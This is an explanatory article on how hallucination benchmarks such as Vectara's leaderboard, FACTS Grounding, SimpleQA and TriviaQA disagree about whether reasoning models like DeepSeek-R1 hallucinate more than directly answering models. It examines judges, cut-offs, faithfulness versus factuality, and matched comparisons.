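# How hallucination benchmarks disagree about whether reasoning models are worse

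## What the dispute is about and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make statements that nothing supports, such as a claim about an event that never happened or a detail in a summary that isn't in the original article. These statements are usually called hallucinations. Companies and academic groups measure how often models hallucinate with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the responses. Since early 2025, these benchmarks have produced opposite results on whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, hallucinate more than models that answer directly.

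Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are a simple example of the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, while DeepSeek-V3 answers directly. *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, a blog post from Vectara, which sells AI tools to businesses, reports a test in which both models summarized supplied texts. Software flagged unsupported material in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. R1 did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model must answer without looking anything up. It answered 30.1% correctly and V3 answered 24.9% correctly, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model.

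Both results can be correct, because Vectara checked each summary against the text the model had received, while DeepSeek checked each answer against a reference answer about the world. Much of the dispute depends on which of these checks people have in mind when they use the word "hallucination", and on which two models they compare.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information, but it only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. A reasoning model goes through an extra stage of post-training, in which it learns to write out long working, with attempts, checks and fresh starts, before its final answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*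 (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates this practice from OpenAI's o1 model.

Developers use two methods in this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of long reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

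DeepSeek reported that it trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning alone to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and DeepSeek scored them with simple rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether a program passed its tests, and whether the reasoning and the answer were in their assigned places. It then adjusted each score relative to the group using A = (r − m) / s, where r is the reward for one response, m is the mean reward of the 16 and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all keep to the format, each correct response gets about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The rules did not assess the quality of the reasoning. They also had no separate score for declining to answer, so a response that declined would have earned the same as a wrong one.

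R1-Zero solved difficult problems, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore began training R1 with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before running reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model again on a mixture of reasoning and non-reasoning material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning in which other models scored some of the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

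Some developers skip part of the sequence and use only reinforcement learning, while others use only fine-tuning, usually on text from a stronger reasoning model, which is called distillation. Yao and colleagues found that the full sequence tended to improve factual recall and that the shortened ones tended to damage it, so the label "reasoning model" covers systems that behave differently.

A reasoning model can be called worse only in comparison with another model. Its non-reasoning counterpart is the directly answering model closest to it in origin, which for R1 is V3. The two share a base model, but V3 went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and R1 reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. A difference between them may therefore come from the reasoning or from anything else in their separate post-training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B allows a cleaner test because the same weights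 (the numbers that training sets) can run with intermediate reasoning (thinking on) or without it (thinking off). A comparison in which only the reasoning differs is called a matched comparison. But if training for reasoning damaged the model's store of facts, the damage would be present in both modes, and switching thinking off would not reveal it.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Suppose a user gives a model a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they were held according to the document. The document supports the answer "Mars", which is false, but not "Paris", which is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that an answer can be factual and still be a hallucination. The example separates faithfulness, which is whether the text the model received supports its output, from factuality, which is whether the output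 is true of the world.

*Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara's follow-up to its first post, describes a typical real case. The source text named a television show, *Weekly Idol*, and its two hosts, and R1's summary called it a South Korean show. This is true, but the source text did not mention it. An addition that the source does not support but that is true or acceptable to a reader is a benign hallucination. It counts as an error in a test of faithfulness but not in a test of factuality.

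Researchers also disagree about what should count as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies the word to confident answers that are not true, which makes it a matter of factuality. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the input or the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might say at the end of 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. Under their definition, that answer is out of date but is not a hallucination.

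That definition usefully separates ignorance of recent events from invention, but it is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know exactly what a model's training data contains. Bang and colleagues build their recall questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, object that a model writing at length may draw on some other source, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article does not prove a conflict with the training data. They also object that faithfulness tests partly measure instruction-following, since straying from a supplied text may reflect poor instruction-following more than a tendency to invent. Whatever their titles, most tests without a supplied text measure something closer to factuality, because they end up checking answers against the world.

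### Abstentions and judges

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or stating that it does not know, and benchmarks differ considerably in how they treat abstentions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) sort every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. One example question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. An answer that gives Weghorst but hesitantly adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because the addition contradicts the correct answer even though it is hedged.

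Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and declines those it isn't confident about. Abstaining prevents false statements without adding knowledge, so a model can hallucinate less than another while knowing less. A benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, which gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess. OpenAI's explanation of why hallucinations persist centres on this incentive.

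Another model, the judge, nearly always classifies the responses, since there are thousands of them. Short answers are fairly easy to judge because the judge is given the reference answer along with the response. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with the judge on two. Summaries are harder because the judge must detect when a plausible phrase has no basis in the source. Vectara used both HHEM, a small model built for this purpose, and general-purpose language models. Both kinds of judge rated R1 less faithful than V3, but by very different margins. They differed on which was less faithful between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its GPT-4o, which answers directly.

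### Four families of test

The benchmarks in the dispute fall into four families, according to what the model has to do.

- **Summarizing a supplied text.** The model receives an article and must summarize it without adding anything. Vectara's test is the best-known case, and the judge checks only whether the article supports the summary.
- **Closed-book recall.** The model receives a short factual question, with no documents and no web search, and must produce the answer from what it learned in training. SimpleQA has 4,326 such questions, which its makers chose because at least one of several earlier OpenAI models had got each of them wrong.
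- **Questions that cannot be answered.** The model receives a question with no available answer, often about something that does not exist, and should recognize this. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request to describe Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that is not real. A model that praises its collection of novels has failed.
- **Long answers checked claim by claim.** The model writes freely on a subject, and a judge breaks the response into single claims and looks for evidence for each. In the legal, medical and research questions of HALLUHARD, models must also cite sources, and a claim fails if the source does not exist or does not contain what the model attributed to it.

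The same habit can help a model in one family of tests and hurt it in another. A model that readily supplies background knowledge will do badly at summaries, where an added detail such as "South Korean" counts as an error, but may do well at recall. A model that guesses readily will get more correct answers in a closed-book test but do very badly when asked about a bookstore that does not exist. The number of claims also matters for long answers. A model that writes twice as much can make more false statements in total and still have a lower hallucination rate, because Fan and colleagues divide the hallucinated claims by all the claims the judge could verify.

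### How the question became public

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Vectara published its comparison soon after. Because the judges had disagreed about o1 and GPT-4o, Vectara wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions about reasoning models in general. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025) brought the finding to a wider audience on 5 February. In the article, Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, argued that reasoning alone was not to blame and that DeepSeek had failed to preserve other abilities while fine-tuning the model.

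The question drew much more attention after 16 April, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card, or safety report, for its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, the company's set of questions about people, o3 had about twice the hallucination rate of its predecessor, o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and called for more research into the cause. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, doubted that the figure deserved the dozens of headlines it received, and noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test. A more basic problem with treating the result as evidence against reasoning is that o1 is a reasoning model too, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would compare with one that answers directly.

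On 5 May The New York Times published an article that The Star reprinted the next day as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The article presented OpenAI's recall results and Vectara's summarization results as signs of a single trend among reasoning systems. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", but acknowledged the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini.

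An academic paper by Yao and colleagues took up the question the same month, starting from an apparent contradiction between R1's better result on SimpleQA and o3's worse hallucinations. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek had reported only the share of correct answers, and by that measure o3 also scored slightly higher than o1 on SimpleQA. It was o3's hallucination rate that got worse, and DeepSeek's paper does not give that rate for R1.

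Further research has not settled whether reasoning models hallucinate more. In January 2026, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* found growing evidence that they do, but described this as debated for models with complete post-training. A month later, Fan and colleagues reported that thinking reduced hallucinations in long conversations. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that do not exist, found higher rates in reasoning models, but no increase when a model had a larger reasoning budget. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares thinking and non-thinking variants within the same model family. With thinking on, two of Anthropic's Claude models made fewer errors when the answer was in the supplied context, but more when they had to work out what would happen next.

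## Faithfulness to a supplied text

The finding that R1 hallucinates more than V3 comes from a leaderboard that Vectara has run since 2023. Most of the public argument about reasoning models and supplied texts goes back to this leaderboard, and so depends largely on how Vectara produces the numbers.

### How Vectara scores a summary

For its first two years, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used the same set of about 1,000 short texts for every model, most of them from CNN and the Daily Mail, according to the leaderboard's page. Each model received the same prompt, with instructions to summarize the passage concisely and stick to it. The median text was about 217 words long, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. All but one of these researchers have worked at Vectara.

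Vectara's detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), then compares each summary with its source and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the source fully supports the summary. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. One unsupported adjective can be enough to bring a score below 0.5, and a summary with five invented facts counts the same as a summary with one.

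Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, because a model could otherwise look faithful by declining the difficult texts. Refusals matter little for the models that started the dispute, since R1, V3 and GPT-4o summarized every text and o1 summarized 99.9% of them.

Vectara also sells HHEM to businesses, and it ends its second post on R1 by recommending HHEM over general-purpose language models as judges. The company therefore has a commercial interest in results that only its own detector picks up. But it released the summaries from the original leaderboard and an open version of the detector, so outsiders can check much of the work.

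### How large the gaps are

Besides HHEM, Vectara used general-purpose language models as judges. It borrowed this method from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind (2024) had introduced the month before R1's release. Vectara averaged these judges' verdicts in pairs, and did the same for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
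| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

With about 1,000 texts, each percentage point is about ten summaries. As a rough rule, if two models have *a* and *b* flagged summaries out of the same large number, chance alone seldom makes the counts differ by more than 2 × √(*a* + *b*). HHEM flagged about 143 of R1's summaries and 39 of V3's. That gap of 104 is well above the 27 or so that chance could explain, so HHEM responded to a real difference between the two models.

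The language-model judges give much weaker evidence. Their gaps between R1 and V3 are 11 to 14 summaries, and the rule allows 14 to 17. All three pairings of judges found a gap in the same direction, but each judge appears in two pairings, so the results are not independent. The rule is also slightly too strict here, because it treats the two sets of summaries as unrelated even though both models summarized the same texts. These judges probably detected a small difference, about a tenth the size of the one HHEM found.

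HHEM flagged more summaries from o1 than from GPT-4o (about 24 versus 15), but every pair of language models flagged about five fewer from o1 than from GPT-4o. Chance could explain each of these gaps, so Vectara was right to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the OpenAI models, and the apparent conflict between the judges may be noise.

A typical summary from R1 was almost as good as one from V3, with a median HHEM score of 0.91 against 0.93. But R1's scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 against 0.06, and its low-scoring summaries pulled its mean down to 0.82, against 0.92 for V3.

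A fixed cut-off magnifies a difference in spread. Suppose one model's scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, while another's are mostly in that range but some fall as low as 0.3. Only the second model has summaries below a cut-off of 0.5, so its hallucination rate can look much higher even though most of its summaries are as good as the first model's. R1's mean score was about a ninth lower than V3's, but its hallucination rate was nearly four times as high. Vectara suspected that R1 produced many borderline summaries. If that is right, a slightly lower cut-off would have shrunk the gap, but the post gives rates for only one cut-off.

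The published numbers for V3 are also not quite consistent. By Cantelli's inequality, at most about 2.4% of scores with V3's mean and standard deviation can lie below 0.5, even allowing for rounding, but Vectara's rate for V3 is 3.9%. Either the standard deviation is wrong, or the rate comes from a different cut-off or a different set of scores. The smallest standard deviation that would fit the rate is about 0.08, which is still far below R1's, so the general picture doesn't change.

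### What R1 added

In a follow-up post, Vectara gave examples of what R1 was adding. Besides adding "South Korean" to its summary of *Weekly Idol*, R1 described the film *Rio* as animated and wrote "COVID-19" where an article gave only case numbers and a date in March. When a report said that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", R1 called it a cannabis grow house.

Vectara classes all of these as benign hallucinations, a category it took from FaithBench, a collection of summaries in which human annotators labelled the unsupported parts. The cannabis case shows how much the category depends on the reader. The inference is natural, but the same report mentions an arrest, and a newspaper editor might not want a summary to name the drug before the police did.

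To find out how common such additions were, Vectara had five people read 50 pairs of summaries, in which R1 and V3 had each summarized the same text. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They judged the hallucinations benign in 33 of R1's 46, but in only 7 of V3's 19. This leaves 13 summaries from R1 and 12 from V3 with a more serious hallucination.

That near-tie is the best evidence that R1's poor result came mainly from true additions, but Vectara drew its random sample only from pairs in which HHEM had flagged one summary and cleared the other. HHEM flagged 143 of R1's summaries and 39 of V3's, so R1 must have been the flagged model in at least 79% of the eligible pairs. The totals of 46 and 19 therefore partly reflect this selection and can't serve as hallucination rates. Vectara acknowledges that the selection may have inflated the benign share for R1. The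 selection also excluded every text on which both models had failed, where serious errors might be more common.

The tie is more striking in one respect given that most of these pairs were chosen because HHEM had flagged R1's summary and not V3's. Human readers still found almost as many serious errors in V3's summaries as in R1's, so HHEM must have missed quite a few of them.

Vectara also used the 50 pairs to compare the judges with the human readers. HHEM agreed with the readers on 88% of R1's summaries, and a language model with a simple prompt agreed on 14%. This gap doesn't show decisively that HHEM is the better judge, because the readers had found hallucinations in 46 of the 50 summaries, and a judge that flagged everything would have agreed with them 92% of the time. V3's summaries are a better test because the readers' verdicts were more evenly split between hallucinated and clean.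 On those summaries, HHEM agreed with the readers 70% of the time and the language model with the simple prompt 63%, while a judge that cleared everything would have agreed 62% of the time.

The language models were clearly too lenient, even about serious hallucinations. A judge that matched the readers on only 7 of R1's 50 summaries caught at most 7 of the 46 hallucinated ones, so it missed at least 6 of the 13 serious cases. Asking the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence raised its agreement on R1 to 78%, though it did slightly worse on V3. The rates of 3.1% to 4.4% that language-model judges gave R1 in Vectara's first post are therefore probably too low, while 14.3% is too high if true additions are acceptable.

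Vectara then copied R1's reasoning about each text into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary from it. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, against 3.9% without the reasoning, a difference of about six summaries that could easily be chance. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%, or about 15 summaries rather than 39, which is more than chance would explain. Vectara concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause of R1's result. At the least, R1's written reasoning did not raise the hallucination rate when V3 wrote the summaries.

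### How well HHEM agrees with people

In the largest check on HHEM, Tamber and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful summaries it clears. The open version of HHEM scored 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, on FaithBench, which has ten summaries for each of 75 articles.

HHEM's result on FaithBench makes it look somewhat worse than it is. FaithBench is built from articles on which detectors, including HHEM, had often disagreed, so it contains a disproportionate share of HHEM's difficult cases. The comparison also left out benign additions, which Vectara believes HHEM is especially good at finding. On three other collections, the open version of HHEM scored between 64% and 77%. Across all four, it averaged 65.8%, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o with the FACTS Grounding prompt. It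 is unclear how far these figures apply to the leaderboard, because Tamber and colleagues state that the leaderboard used the open version, while its own page names the commercial one.

Vectara has advertised much better results for the commercial version, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed hallucinations and false alarms) more than 30% higher than that of GPT-4, now an old model, on RAGTruth, another collection with human labels. Vectara also trained the open version on RAGTruth's training examples. If it did the same with the commercial version, the test examples were similar to ones that version had learned from.

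For the dispute about reasoning models, how a detector ranks models matters more than its accuracy on single summaries. Tamber and colleagues ranked FaithBench's ten models by the number of summaries in which people had found a hallucination of any kind. Compared with that ranking, Vectara's leaderboard had 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the wrong order, while a random ranking would get about 22 wrong on average. The difference between 1.5% and 2.4% on this leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about which of two models a careful human reader would rank higher.

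Tamber and colleagues proposed a replacement, FaithJudge, in which a language model judges a new summary after being shown several other summaries of the same article with the hallucinations marked by people. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench and put only 6 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. It tends to flag too few summaries, and it passed 50 of the 84 whose worst fault was a benign addition.

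FaithJudge's leaderboard also covers answers to questions and descriptions written from structured data. In a selection of results that Tamber and colleagues presented in November 2025, reasoning models did well:

| Model | Hallucination rate by FaithJudge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% |
| R1-0528 (R1's update of May 2025) | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.52% |
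| GPT-4o | 15.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.05% |

Vectara's original leaderboard gave the updated R1 a hallucination rate of 7.7% and GPT-4o 1.5%, which reverses their order under FaithJudge. The different tasks and FaithJudge's tolerance of benign additions could each explain part of the reversal. A reasoning model used as a judge might also favour the output of other reasoning models, but tests with other judges show little sign of this. As judges, both o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first, ahead of o3-mini itself. The selection of models doesn't include V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, so it can't show whether the updated R1 was more faithful than V3.

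### Pairs of models on the original leaderboard

The original leaderboard has several pairs, including R1 and V3. The table combines the four pairs in Vectara's follow-up post with three more from its August 2025 rankings. The last column applies the same rough rule for chance.

| Less or no reasoning | More reasoning | Rates | Average words per summary | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 88 → 77 | Yes, worse |
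| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% → 16.1% | 68 → 202 | Yes, worse |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 1.5% → 2.4% | 78 → 73 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.3% → 1.8% | 60 → 73 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.0% → 7.7% | 79 → 139 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.4% → 4.5% | 98 → 100 | No |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% → 1.4% | 84 → 96 | Yes, better |

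Only two pairs show a clear increase, and both involve early open models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote summaries three times as long as its counterpart's, which gave it many more opportunities to add claims that weren't in the source. In the other pair, R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, so length can't explain its result.

The gap closed with DeepSeek's next versions. The updated R1 hallucinated about half as often as the original, and the updated V3, which still answered directly, hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor. An ordinary update thus raised V3's rate by four percentage points without making it a reasoning model, which is a good reason for caution about comparing any two separately trained models.

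The last two rows come closest to a matched comparison. Vectara ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same model name in both modes, and its rate hardly changed. GPT-5's rate fell by more than two thirds at high effort, although the minimal setting may still involve a little reasoning. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini was 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default and 5.1% at high effort, and the gap between low and high could be due to chance. These comparisons, and the earlier HalluWorld result that thinking reduced two Claude models' errors when the answer was in the context, suggest that switching reasoning on does not in itself make a model less faithful to short texts.

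### The harder leaderboard of November 2025

By late 2025 the best models scored so similarly on the original leaderboard that it no longer separated them well. Vectara replaced it in November with a private collection of over 7,700 texts, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read). About half are fairly simple, such as a magazine-style article on panic attacks, and half are complex, such as the manual for a processor chip. The subjects include law, medicine, finance and technology.

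The prompt also became stricter. The model must use only the passage, under the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must keep the original's tone and be no more than a fifth of its length. If the model can't summarize the text, it must reply with a fixed sentence. HHEM still scores the summaries.

Rates rose sharply, and several prominent reasoning models exceeded 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. With this many texts, a gap of just over one percentage point is more than chance would explain, so these differences are real, at least as HHEM measures them.

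The new rates do not isolate the effect of reasoning, however. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differ in size and generation as well as in how much they reason. Vectara also changed the texts and the prompt at the same time, so the rates don't show whether reasoning models do poorly because of long documents, technical ones or the ban on inference. Rates were higher for longer texts and for complex ones, which at least shows that the original leaderboard's short news items were an easy test.

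The standings looked similar in a May 2026 snapshot published by CodingFleet, a company that sells access to AI models. GPT-5.4 Mini had a hallucination rate of 5.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.6%, GPT-5.5 9.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 12.0%. Based on the leaderboard, CodingFleet claims that reasoning modes hallucinate two to three times as much in every model family, which it calls a "reasoning tax".

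The pairs it offers do not show that reasoning caused the higher rates, because none of them compares the same weights with thinking on and off. It compares DeepSeek-R1 (11.3%) with the later V3.2 (5.3%), Grok 4 Fast with reasoning (20.2%) with Grok 3, a different model (5.8%), and GPT-5 with the later GPT-5.4, using an approximate figure for GPT-5.4. The increases may be real, but they could equally come from differences in the models' age, size or training.

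Hosting is another source of error. CodingFleet's page shows that the same model can get different results depending on which company runs it. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 4.1% at one host and 4.9% at another, and DeepSeek V3.2's was 5.8% and 6.3%. Hosts sometimes add their own instructions or compress a model's weights to save money. A gap of less than a percentage point between two models may therefore come from hosting rather than the models themselves, even when the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

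### FACTS Grounding

A summary can score well on Vectara's test by saying very little. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model that copied the whole article would also technically avoid hallucinating. Google DeepMind designed FACTS Grounding to prevent this by requiring a response to be accurate with respect to the supplied document and detailed enough to answer the user's request. The original version used three language models from different companies as judges, so that no developer's model would be the sole judge of its own output.

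Scores are much lower under this rule. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the grounding part of a later, broader FACTS benchmark. Subtracting these scores from 100 doesn't give figures comparable to Vectara's hallucination rates, because faithful responses also fail if they are too thin. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the leader here, although it had missed the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. That is consistent with a model that gives fuller answers and risks more errors by doing so, but the three scores include no non-reasoning counterpart, so they don't show whether reasoning is responsible.

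*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language evaluation from the University of Hong Kong's business school, scored 37 models, 15 of them reasoning models, separately on faithfulness and factuality. GPT-5 in its thinking mode ranked first overall. Most of the models were better at staying faithful to supplied material than at getting facts right. Because the overall ranking combines the two scores, GPT-5's first place doesn't show whether it did well on faithfulness, factuality or both, but it is evidence against a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more.

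### Is this only a test of obedience?

Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure instruction-following, and this applies well to the *Weekly Idol* summary. R1 added information despite an instruction to use only the text, and a different prompt might have made the same addition welcome.

If this explanation were complete, most of the extra errors of reasoning models would be true additions from outside the text. The 50 pairs that people read fit this prediction well. Benign errors accounted for almost all of R1's excess over V3. R1 also recalls facts better, which makes the result even weaker evidence of a general tendency to make things up. Vectara's leaderboard page goes too far when it calls summarization a good analogue for how truthful models are overall.

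But obedience to the instruction does not explain all the errors these tests find. Tamber and colleagues cite a Grok-3 summary of a news report about an explosion at a chemical plant in China. The report called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary called it carcinogenic. The report said that the authorities had planned to build the plant in Xiamen but moved the project after protests, while the summary said the plant itself had moved from there. Neither mistake required outside knowledge. Both misrepresent the report, so no change to the instruction would make the summary a good one. The 13 serious cases from R1 and the 12 from V3 would also be errors under any reasonable prompt.

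The objection also has a practical answer, since many users need the model to keep to the supplied text. Businesses often use language models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and the model writes an answer from the results. A lawyer asking about a contract wants to know what is in it, not what such contracts usually contain. If the documents are confidential or newer than the model's training data, its background knowledge is likely to be out of date or irrelevant. A reader who sees only the summary also cannot tell a true addition from a false one, and the source would not confirm either.

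This reply justifies the test for people who build such systems, and they had good reason to worry about R1's 14.3%. But it doesn't support the broader claim that newspapers drew from the same figure. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick explanation of an article may be glad to learn that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean, and most of the gap between R1 and V3 was harmless for that person.

Separate rates for benign and serious hallucinations would serve both kinds of user, but so far no automatic judge can supply them reliably. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it classified only 10 of the 84 benign ones correctly and labeled 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. FaithBench's human annotators also often disagreed with one another about which additions were benign.

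## Recall of facts without documents

R1's background knowledge counted against it in Vectara's summarization test but helps it in closed-book tests. R1 gets more questions right than V3 on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the two main question sets in this part of the dispute.

### The question sets

OpenAI's AI trainers, people who write and check material for its models, wrote the SimpleQA questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. Trainers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, but they could ask which city the couple met in. The questions also had to draw wrong answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. A second trainer answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed.

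A third trainer later answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty. One faulty question was about the year the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found further problems with SimpleQA's questions. For example, 119 of them asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions, allowing only one per source page, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and answer types, and fixing or dropping questions whose sources conflicted.

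SimpleQA Verified also changed the grading rules, so some answers that were incorrect in SimpleQA now count as correct or "not attempted". For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the original rules, but the new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one used to be incorrect and is now "not attempted".

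Cleaning SimpleQA made it easier, so Haas and colleagues made it harder again by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This puts those three models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower overall on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, while the reasoning model o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The original set has a similar bias against GPT-4. Comparisons on either set therefore tend to favour newer reasoning models over GPT-4o.

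*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is older and easier than SimpleQA. It contains about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Joshi and colleagues paired the questions with documents to test reading comprehension, but researchers who study recall leave the documents out. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions for other people, and nobody selected them to be difficult for language models. V3 answers about three quarters of them correctly, compared with about a quarter of the questions in SimpleQA.

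### Accuracy before and after training for reasoning

Yao and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on all of SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answered correctly.

| Training for reasoning | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
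| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
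| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

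All four models that went through both kinds of training gained accuracy on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. By the rough rule used earlier for Vectara's results, chance could explain the SimpleQA gains of Qwen3-32B and the larger GLM model, but none of the four TriviaQA gains. Of the eight models that had only one kind of training, six lost accuracy on SimpleQA and six on TriviaQA.

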